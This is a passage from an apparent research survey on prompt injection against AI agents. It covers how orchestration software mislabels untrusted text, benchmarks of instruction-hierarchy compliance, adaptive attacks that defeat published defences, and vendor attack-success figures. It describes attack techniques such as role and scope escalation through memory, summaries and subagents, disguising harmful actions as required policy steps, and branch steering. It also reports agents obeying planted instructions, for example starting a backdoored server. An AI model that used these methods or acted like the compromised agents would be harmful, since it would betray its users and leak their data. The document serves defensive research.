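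Others have also reported injections on the open web, outside researchers' demonstrations. Forcepoint, a security company, published evidence of them in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes web-based attacks it observed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an academic study of how common injections are on web pages and what they aim to do.

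Google's results are still weak evidence about enterprise assistants. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login, including most social media, and it cannot contain a company's mailbox, ticket queue or sales database, which held the hostile text in several of these cases. Someone who wants a particular company's contracts can also write text for that company's assistant and send it directly, rather than posting it on a website for any assistant that visits.

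Google's search would probably have missed EchoLeak's text on a web page, because its first step looked for phrases typical of prompt injection. EchoLeak's email succeeded because it avoided those phrases and read like a message to an employee. Google acknowledges that its method can miss uncommon wording, so its finding of low sophistication applies mainly to attacks that were easy to recognise.

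A company has to search its own records to find out whether anyone has tried this on its assistant. Noma advised Salesforce customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions or formatting. Such a search would find a crude attempt, but an instruction that resembles a normal business request would be as hard to spot as it was for the assistant.

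## Whether origin labels survive the orchestration layer

Origin tags and instruction priority both depend on the model receiving correct origin labels. The researchers who disclosed the flaws in Copilot, Agentforce and Now Assist could not check from outside whether it did. In 2026 several groups studied the orchestration software directly, mostly in programming agents, whose code is easier to obtain than an office assistant's.

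### Twelve agents and 282 ways into the context

Li and colleagues, whose September study found no uniform practice for assigning roles, examined Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and eight other agents. They describe every context source by three properties:

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$$

$s_k$ is the text the source supplies, $\rho_k$ is the role under which it enters the context, and $\sigma_k$ is its scope, which determines how long and how widely the agent keeps loading it. Session scope covers one run of the agent, project scope covers every run in one project folder, and user scope covers all of a user's projects.

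An attacker can benefit from role escalation, where text from source $j$ ends up in a source $k$ with a higher role ($\rho_k > \rho_j$), or from scope escalation, where it ends up in one with a wider scope ($\sigma_k > \sigma_j$). A tool result normally has a low role and disappears when the session ends. If the false procedure in the supplier's quote led the purchasing assistant to copy it into a file of standing instructions, the procedure would gain both a higher role and a wider scope, because the software would load it in every later session and present it as a user or system message.

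To find such sources, Li and colleagues built a tool called CORA. A language model reads an agent's code and lists the sources, with a role and scope for each. Because the model can be wrong, CORA then places a random string in each source, starts the agent and intercepts its request to the model provider. The message that contains the string shows the source's real role. CORA also starts the agent twice in one folder and once in another, and a source whose string appears all three times has user scope. In the code-reading step, the model found 28 of the 30 sources that the researchers had listed by hand for Codex and 38 of the 42 for Gemini CLI, with one false report.

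CORA listed 463 sources across the twelve agents. It discarded 161, mostly because nobody could put free text into them, and confirmed 282 of the others. Of these, 183 entered the context in the system role, 60 in the user role, 9 in the assistant role and 30 in the tool role. The system role is right for a company's own instructions, but some of the sources given that role contain text from strangers. For example, when Claude Code starts in a software project, it adds the five latest commit messages to its system message. Commit messages are short notes attached to code changes, and outsiders who propose changes write them too. The agents also assign different roles to a project's instruction file. Codex and Claude Code load it as a user message, while six others give it the system role.

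The researchers then paired each source with every source of higher role or wider scope in the same agent, which produced 1,761 possible routes. For each route, they put an instruction in the lower source telling the agent to copy a harmless command into the higher one. They then removed the original instruction, restarted the agent and gave it an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the copied command reached the context on 1,315 routes, and the agent obeyed it on 1,034.

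Li and colleagues call all 282 sources vulnerable, but their random-string test doesn't fully support that claim. It shows that text in a source reaches the model under a certain role, but not that an outsider can write there. The largest group, 97 sources, consists of settings in configuration files, which an outsider can usually change only by first misleading the agent. The 1,761 routes also begin with a source that the researchers had already filled with hostile text. But the researchers used one simple template for the instructions, and a skilled attacker might succeed on more routes.

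OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings. New versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the risk, although Li and colleagues do not say what changed. They also want vendors to publish a context manifest, a list of every source an agent loads with its role and scope. A company could use one to find out that an agent treats commit messages as system text, but only the vendor could correct that.

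### Origin level and assigned level

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, offer a precise test for a false label. They use three levels: tool, user and, at the top, system-effective, which includes system and developer messages. A piece of content $c$ has an origin level $P(c)$, the level at which it first enters the agent. It also has an assigned level $P_{\text{har}}^{(\tau)}(c)$, the level that the orchestration layer gives it when it builds the context at step $\tau$. The software has raised the content's privilege if

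$$P_{\text{har}}^{(\tau)}(c) > P(c)$$

The origin level never changes, but the assigned level can change whenever the software builds a new context. This often happens during delegation, because a subagent starts a new conversation. The main agent writes the task, perhaps after reading a stranger's document, and the software delivers the task to the subagent as a user message.

He et al. tested this on Codex with GPT-5.5, using a project that contained an instruction to start a server with an obvious back door. When the model received the instruction as text from a tool, it inspected the server, identified the danger and refused. When the main agent passed the instruction to a subagent, the same model received it as a user message and started the server. Automatic permission reviewers, which are models that approve or block an agent's actions, can also misclassify such relabelled text as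 the user's consent.

The comparison changes more than the role, because the subagent also lacked the surrounding documents and what the main agent had learned from them. This missing context may explain some of the difference. But delegation causes both changes at once, so a company that uses subagents faces the combined effect.

Stored goals and scheduled tasks also raise the trust level of text. An agent saves a prompt through a tool call, and the software later sends it back to the agent as a user message. By then, the document that led the agent to save the prompt may no longer be in the context.

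The test detects software that changes a text's origin label, but it misses software that assigns the wrong label at the start, because the origin level depends on how a text first enters the agent and not on who wrote it. According to Li and colleagues, when Claude Code opens a file in a downloaded package, it also loads any instruction file in its own format from that folder as a user message. The instruction file's origin level is then "user" even though a stranger wrote it, so the test finds no escalation.

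Vendors can lower the level of authority assigned to content once they know it is too high. Cisco found that Claude Code loaded users' memories into its system prompt, where altered memories made it recommend insecure practices. Version 2.1.50 removed them from the system prompt. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview published in April, describes the attack method as disclosed and fixed. In version 2.1.88, which Li and colleagues tested, a project's memory file arrives as a user message, which ranks below the system prompt but has the same authority as the user's own instructions.

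### Summaries, memories and handoffs

Compaction also relabels text. During a long task, the software replaces earlier conversation with a model-written summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every one put the summary into the context as a user message, and the code of eight other agents and toolkits does the same. Because a summary mixes the user's requests with text from documents, the document text gains the user's rank.

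This can defeat a check outside the model. Progent, described earlier, derives its policy, a list of permitted calls, from the user's request. Suppose a user asks a banking agent what he spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an outsider. Progent refuses the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. The summary then lists the refused payment as unfinished work, and the next policy permits it. Fei and colleagues had altered Progent to write a new policy for each request. Progent's own integrations write one per session, but with that setting the agent completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when each request got a new policy.

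A better summariser helps only partly, because the strongest models usually marked planted commands as suspicious but rarely marked false facts. In one test, the user had said which account should receive the rent, and an attacker's notice stated a different one as fact. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

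Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness affects any system that sees only text and not its authors. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the system allows a payment to the account in a record when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker did. Then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

$P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If a forged notice looks exactly like a genuine one, the distance is zero, and the system must accept both equally often. A better prompt cannot change this, because the system still reads identical text in both cases. The software can overcome this limit only if it has information about who wrote each part of the text.

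The model that writes a saved memory can itself add false authority to it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested several models on writing notes for later use in procurement, finance and cybersecurity. In every field, every model wrote notes that recorded permission the original exchange did not contain. Giving the same notes to a different model to act on changed the rate of unauthorised actions by less than one percentage point, so a company gains little by changing the model that reads a false note.

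Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSafe*, tested how far hostile text travels through such channels. Their 328 cases cover seven kinds of carrier, including memory, skills (reusable instruction files), session summaries, subagents and shared files. In each case, hostile text enters the agent, a carrier preserves it across a boundary such as a new session, and the user later makes a harmless request that brings it back. A run scores 100 if the agent never touches the hostile text, 40 if the text returns and the agent reads it in the later task, and 0 if the whole attack works. The table gives average scores for three carriers and the attack success rate over all seven:

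| Agent and model | Memory | Subagent | Summary | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.0 | 46.7 | 84.3 | 3.96% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 1.27% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.7 | 59.7 | 65.0 | 13.41% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6-Sol | 39.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.93% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6 | 18.3 | 24.0 | 54.26% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded about four times as often in Claude Code as in Codex, so the orchestration layer matters as well as the model. Claude Code with Sonnet had the lowest attack success rate but only middling scores for the three carriers. Hostile text often made partial progress before something stopped it.

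The researchers also repeated 279 cases with parts of the attack removed, using Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The full attack succeeded 25.8% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when a harmless text replaced the hostile one, and 1.8% when the researchers cleaned the carrier before the later request. The stored text therefore caused nearly all the harm. The scores themselves are rougher because each case ran once, under the most permissive settings, and the 328 cases are variations on 79 designs. The scores also track the text, not its label, so they don't measure how often an attack worked because the text returned under a higher role.

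### Loss without an attacker

Context assembly also damages ordinary information. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied their own agent, which searches records of operating system activity for the causes of faults. In 720 runs its tools returned 11,189 results, and the orchestration layer shortened 3,827 of them to fit a length limit. The results were in JSON, with named fields in a fixed order. The layer kept only the first part of each long result, so it deleted whichever fields came last and left the rest malformed. Among the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. The model had room for more, since the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of its context window.

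Handoffs also lost information. In a separate set of runs, 98 of 554 subtasks passed nothing to the part of the agent that wrote the final verdict. That part could not distinguish a subtask that passed nothing from one that found nothing wrong.

It is less clear how much the cuts affected the answers. In a controlled test, the agent identified the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them. With the cuts, it could still find the name another way, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. On a larger recording with no second route to the answer, it was right in 3 of 6 runs without the cuts and 0 of 5 with them. Sehgal and colleagues measured only one agent and regard the effect on accuracy as an open question.

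They also read the code of seven agent frameworks. Two cut tool results by position. LangChain's core library keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three do not cut tool results, so only the context window limits their length.

The study did not look at origin labels, but a label stored inside a result could disappear in the same way. If the purchasing assistant's search returned the prices first and the suppliers' names at the end, cutting off the end would leave the prices without the names. The orchestration layer can avoid this by keeping the label outside the text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this for memories. The source and trust level are stored as system data, and the permission check reads that data instead of the note's wording.

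### A rule against raising levels

Much of the relabelling above would end if the software followed one rule: derived text never receives a higher level than its least trusted source. If $L$ is the level of a text and $y$ derives from several others, then

$$L(y) \le \min_{x \,\in\, \text{sources}(y)} L(x)$$

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1977 policy by Kenneth Biba, under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. FIDES applies a similar rule within a task, and the 2026 proposals extend it to text that an agent stores and later rereads. The rule limits only what a text can authorise, so the purchasing assistant could still read a summary of the quotes and use the prices in it.

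| Derived text | Usual role | Level under the rule | Legitimate use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a session in which the assistant read the quotes | User | Supplier's | Acting on an instruction that the buyer gave earlier in the session |
| Saved note that a supplier has a new bank account | User or system | Supplier's | Paying a genuine invoice to that account |
| Task for a subagent, written after reading the quotes | User | Supplier's | Further work that the quotes show to be necessary |

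For the summary, this drawback is mostly avoidable. The buyer's own messages do not derive from the quotes, so the software can keep them word for word through compaction, at their original level. Fei and colleagues do this by using a secret key to compute a code from each user message when it arrives. After compaction, ordinary code checks that the list of messages is genuine, complete and in order, and only then uses it to write the policy. The agent still reads the summary for information. In 40 attacked tasks, none of the attacker's actions went through. If a check fails, the policy permits nothing, so an attacker may be able to stop the assistant but not steer it. Any text the buyer pastes into her own message counts as hers, even if a supplier wrote it.

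Saved memories are harder to label because the software often cannot tell which source a note came from. *Kairos* (2026) therefore gives anything an agent writes the combined label of everything it read beforehand. If a buyer says she prefers recycled board and the assistant saves this after opening a supplier's quote, the note gets the supplier's trust level, even though the preference came from the buyer. Hu and colleagues are stricter and treat the model itself as an untrusted source, because hostile text can influence what it writes. Every note it saves therefore starts at the lowest trust level.

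Such a system needs a way to raise a trust level deliberately. In *PerMIT* (2026), the software shows the user the stored text and, if she accepts it, makes a trusted copy of exactly what she saw. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also accepts confirmation by several independent trusted parties. For a new bank account, the buyer should also check a record that the supplier cannot edit. Nobody knows yet how many approvals this would require in daily work. Hu and colleagues plan to measure the number once they have built ClawMMU, which is still only a design.

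The restriction affects delegation most, because a subagent whose only task has the supplier's level of authority has no instruction it is allowed to follow. The orchestration layer can help by sending the buyer's original request as the user message and the main agent's task as supporting material. The subagent could then look up packaging contracts, which the request covers, but it would not be authorized to collect every contract. The restriction also affects useful work. If a quote explains that the price depends on pallet size, the main agent might reasonably need a subagent to email the warehouse for the dimensions. The buyer never mentioned the warehouse, so the software would have to ask her first.

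*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. It calls for research into labels that survive paraphrase without restricting the agent too much.

The rule also preserves any mistake in the first label. If the software loads a stranger's instruction file as a user message, a summary of that file may also get the user's trust level. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* bases the first label on the channel a text arrives through, never on its content, so an attacker cannot get a better label by rewording the text. This works if everything in a channel deserves the same trust. In a shared mailbox, the software would have to check each sender.

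## Whether models keep to the ranking under attack

The orchestration layer may correctly label the supplier's quote as a tool result and the buyer's request as a user message, but an attack in the quote still succeeds if the purchasing assistant's model ignores those labels. How often that happens depends on the model, what the attacker tells it to do and how much effort the attacker makes.

### Thirty-two models on fixed conflicts

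McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured how well models keep to the ranking in *IH-BENCHMARK*. All three work for HiddenLayer, the security company that reported one of Cursor's allowlist flaws. Their test has 2,688 scenarios. In 499, a user asks for something that the system message rules out. In 1,824, a tool result contains an instruction that the user did not ask the model to follow. The other 365 contain no conflict and check whether the model can do the task at all.

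In the simpler tool scenarios, the model receives a conversation in which a tool has already returned an email, calendar entry, file or web page. In others, it acts as a programming, retail or health support agent and has to call the tools itself, which return the planted instruction in a README file, a product description or a support ticket. The model passes if it follows the higher-ranked instruction. Code alone grades many of the scenarios, but 1,103 also use a language model as a judge. The judge agreed with human graders on all 300 responses used to check it.

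McCauley and colleagues ran every scenario five times on 32 configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when a user challenged the system message and 69.6% when a tool result challenged the user. The lower figure matters more for the purchasing assistant, because the supplier's text arrives through a tool.

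OpenAI's GPT 5.4 with medium reasoning had the highest overall score, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 97.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in a tool result. Qwen 3 235B, an older open model, came last and resisted only 5.4% of them. Models that followed the system message over users did not always resist instructions in tool results. Grok 4.20 with reasoning, for example, scored 92.7% on conflicts with users but 61.2% on conflicts with tool results. These were not the newest models even in mid-2026, so the scores show how recent models performed, not the best current ones.

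The average scores also varied with the type of requirement:

| Requirement that the model should keep to | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Format, such as the language of the answer | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Limits on disclosing information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which actions the model may take | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Which arguments and targets an action may have | 91.5% | 76.7% |
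| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | Not tested |
| The user's task and its necessary steps | Not tested | 66.6% |

In conflicts with users, models were worst at obeying a ban on all tool calls, which they did only 53.2% of the time. In conflicts with tool results, they were worst at keeping to the required format, and many changed the language of their answer or added a disclaimer because a document contained an instruction to do so. GLM 5, an open model, kept to limits on disclosure 90.8% of the time but to the required format only 38.0%.

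A model that ranked instructions purely by source would resist format changes and disclosure demands equally well, since a document has no authority to order either. The gap suggests that many models react partly to how harmful an instruction looks, which fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise familiar attacks. McCauley and colleagues mostly used harmless requests to separate following the ranking from general caution, but they could not rule out that developers had trained some models against the specific actions tested.

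When a tool result contained an instruction to misreport what the tool had returned, the average model resisted only 45.4% of the time. This is bad for the buyer, because a supplier may gain more from a false comparison than from stolen contracts.

### What warnings add

A company can try to improve these scores by warning the model in the system message. Without a warning, the models resisted an average of 63.4% of the instructions in tool results. A short statement that tool results are untrusted raised this to 69.3%, and a detailed warning about prompt injection raised it to 76.2%.

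The averages combine very different results from individual models. Grok 4.20 with reasoning went from 31.0% without a warning to 88.9% with the detailed warning, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite went from 31.6% to 35.2%. A company therefore can't know how well the warning works on its own model without testing it.

Warning the model about users had a less consistent effect. Compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override its rule, then fell to 85.0% with the strictest version of the message. That version also required a scripted refusal, and the model failed if it obeyed the rule but refused in other words.

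The way attackers presented their instructions also affected how often models resisted them. Models resisted 75.4% of instructions that just followed the tool's genuine content, but only 64.0% when the text imitated the end of the tool result, acknowledged the genuine content and asked the model to switch tasks. A detailed warning reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

Models that passed usually still did the user's task instead of refusing it. In a sample of 10,000 passes in the tool scenarios, another model judged that 79% completed the task fully and nearly 17% substantially. However, every attack in the benchmark came from a template, and nobody revised an attack after it failed. The scores therefore measure how models handle attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

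### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used to test FIDES, Progent and LLMbda, has the same limitation if researchers use only the attacks supplied with it. It simulates four environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own data, tools, user tasks and attacker goals. In the bank, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, while an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

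The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

test cases for the workspace, Slack, travel and banking, in that order. The attacker's text goes into a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailboxes and accounts to see what changed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language-model judge because a text that fools the agent might fool the judge as well.

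The results include three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which it does what the attacker wanted. A company needs all three, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero.

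A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's incompetence. In the original tests on 2024 models, more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones could not carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which describes a version of AgentDojo with over 900 combinations, explains that the benchmark can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, its failure to carry out the same goal under attack is weak evidence of resistance.

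Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo as a framework for others to extend with new attacks. They warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but offers no real protection. Many researchers nevertheless kept testing new defences on existing attacks.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of twelve published defences to examine what such tests had missed. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

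An adaptive attack is a loop. The attacker proposes several texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to write the next set. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its successes and failures.
- Search methods have a language model vary the most promising texts over many generations.
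- People write and revise the attacks themselves, in this case more than 500 participants in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose a method that they expected to work well:

| Approach | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
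| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers, every case tested for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Checks based on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful material from the model for themselves. Prompt Sandwiching, Spotlighting and StruQ address prompt injection. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Spotlighting and StruQ, described earlier, mark untrusted text or separate it from the instruction.

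Attackers can get past the MELON defence more often if they know how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. The search found texts that got past this check 76% of the time without using any information about how it worked. An attacker with that information could write a text that triggered the malicious call only when the agent was not summarising, which raised the rate to 95%.

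Many successful texts presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, such as a validation required by company policy, rather than telling the model to abandon the task. Repeating the buyer's request offers little protection against this, because the model treats the harmful action as part of that request. The filters had a similar problem, since a sentence about a company procedure looks harmless without information about the company's actual procedures.

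MetaSecAlign shows the largest gap between fixed tests and the search attack. Its originally reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and a company that read only that result would have thought the model nearly safe. The search attack reached 96% on the same benchmark.

On a subset of scenarios, the automated search method succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all. This compares a crowd's combined effort with one program, so it does not mean that a typical participant would have beaten the search.

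The models in these experiments, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, have since been replaced, and the rates do not carry over to their successors. Nasr and colleagues also gave the automated attacks generous computing resources and sometimes a filter's confidence score, which a supplier would not normally see. The paper is best read as evidence about testing, because the same defences looked strong or useless depending on whether the attacker could respond to them.

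Nasr and colleagues also give a reason to expect more from newer training methods. They note that training gave image models real resistance only when researchers kept producing new attacks against the model as it learned. IH-Challenge, described earlier, partly does this in training models to follow the ranking of instructions.

### The developers' figures for 2026

Developers now publish some results against stronger attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for several models on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection:

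| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen to work widely. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had reached nearly perfect scores.

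In this one test, the gap between models is large enough to matter to a buyer. But Anthropic helped design the test and published the comparison, and a fixed set of attacks does not measure how well an attacker could do by targeting Opus 5 specifically.

Other tests of the same models give very different numbers. VentureBeat reports that single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time with reasoning on and safeguards off, and 0.5% with safeguards on. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be compatible with it at the 95% confidence level.

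An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. A manufacturer could not predict from either figure alone how the model would handle supplier quotes.

OpenAI's figures measure something different again. For GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found a score for resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. A higher score is better, whereas a lower number is better for Anthropic's attack success rate. OpenAI claims that the newer GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. A jailbreak comes from the user, so this claim does not establish how well Astra resists instructions in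 a stranger's document.

Test results can differ because of the model, the attacks, the number of attempts, the type of task or the safeguards around the model. They can also differ because one test may report the share of attempts that succeed, while another reports the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Public competitions can remove some of these differences by testing several models on the same scenarios under the same rules. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large competition on indirect prompt injection. The organisers at Gray Swan wrote the paper with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The results of a competition still depend on who takes part and where they spend their time, so a model that few people attack seriously may look safer than it is.

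### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% over 1,000 attempts.

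Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the next. Published results suggest that they often aren't independent. The table compares what testers found with what the formula predicts from the reported rate for a single attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

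| Model and test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If one scenario in a hundred always fails and the others never do, the average rate is 1% for one attempt and still 1% after a hundred. More generally, if scenario $j$ has its own rate $p_j$ and the average of these rates is $\bar p$, then

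$$\text{average of } \big[1-(1-p_j)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

so the simple formula overstates the risk whenever the rates differ and there is more than one attempt. An attacker who repeats the same text also gains little if the model usually responds to it in the same way.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because $p$ rises with each revision. Nasr and colleagues used a loop of this kind. A company can lower the attacker's chance of success by noticing the early failures and blocking the sender.

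Dependence between outcomes matters less for how much harm to expect. If a thousand hostile emails each have a 1% chance of success, ten will succeed on average whether or not the outcomes are linked. The number of successes varies more when they are linked. For example, an email sent to a hundred employees who use the same assistant may fail for all of them or work on many at once.

### A higher cost or a boundary

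Developers do not claim to have eliminated the risk. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for adaptive attacks on an Anthropic model as still a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The developers' case for pursuing lower rates anyway is that they make attacks more expensive. If an attempt costs $c$ and a success is worth $V$ to the attacker, the attempt pays only when

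$$pV > c$$

If $p$ falls tenfold, the target must be worth ten times as much to justify an attack. The trained model in the IH-Challenge study made attacks harder for its paid attackers in this way. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Google's search of public web pages found mostly such attempts.

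The argument is weaker when $c$ is close to zero, as it is for an email. Finding a text that works may take a lot of work, but the attacker has to do it only once and can then send the text to every company that uses the same product. A supplier who wants one customer's contracts can also practise on its own copy of the assistant, where failed attempts alert nobody.

Critics therefore want a security boundary to hold against the strongest attacker, including one who knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours does not meet that standard, even if most attackers would not bother.

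For a company, the choice depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. If a hostile document can only spoil the tone of a summary, a model that resists 98% of attackers may be good enough. If one email can give a supplier all its competitors' contracts, neither a 2% nor a 20% failure rate justifies letting the model decide alone whether to send them. At the lower rate, the loss is just likely to happen later.

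## What privilege and influence checks miss and what they cost

If the model should not decide alone whether contracts leave the company, ordinary code has to decide. That code can reliably block calls that break a rule, but it does not prevent harm that breaks no rule, and the strictest designs also block a good deal of legitimate work.

### Harm through permitted calls

In the CaMeL example, a false comparison could reach the buyer's manager through permitted calls. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in FIDES. In their example, a user asks for a summary of three emails, and one contains an instruction for the isolated model to return an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary in a call that complies with policy. A company could require the text of every message to be trusted, but the assistant could then no longer send summaries of outsiders' emails, because those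 summaries are never trusted.

Reported attack success rates can leave out attacks that target only the agent's answer. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) presents a design that accepts a change to company data only if the user's request states every recipient, amount and object involved. None of 13,935 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it, but that count excludes the one attacker goal that asks only for a sentence in the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues say that CapLite does not defend against that goal. The design also does not protect the text of a message.

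An attacker can also influence which of several permitted steps the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through a computer's screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program in advance with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner that the agent has to close. During the task, a separate model looks at the screen and reports whether there is a banner. An attacker cannot add steps to this program but can place an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The model reports a banner, so the agent follows the planner's branch for closing it, clicks on the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's website.

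Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested CaMeL without its data policies, because rules about clicks are hard to write when the same click can log a user in or delete a file. Office tools have clearer functions, so rules work better for them. But a purchasing program with a branch for suppliers who report a new bank account would have a similar weakness, because any supplier could trigger that branch.

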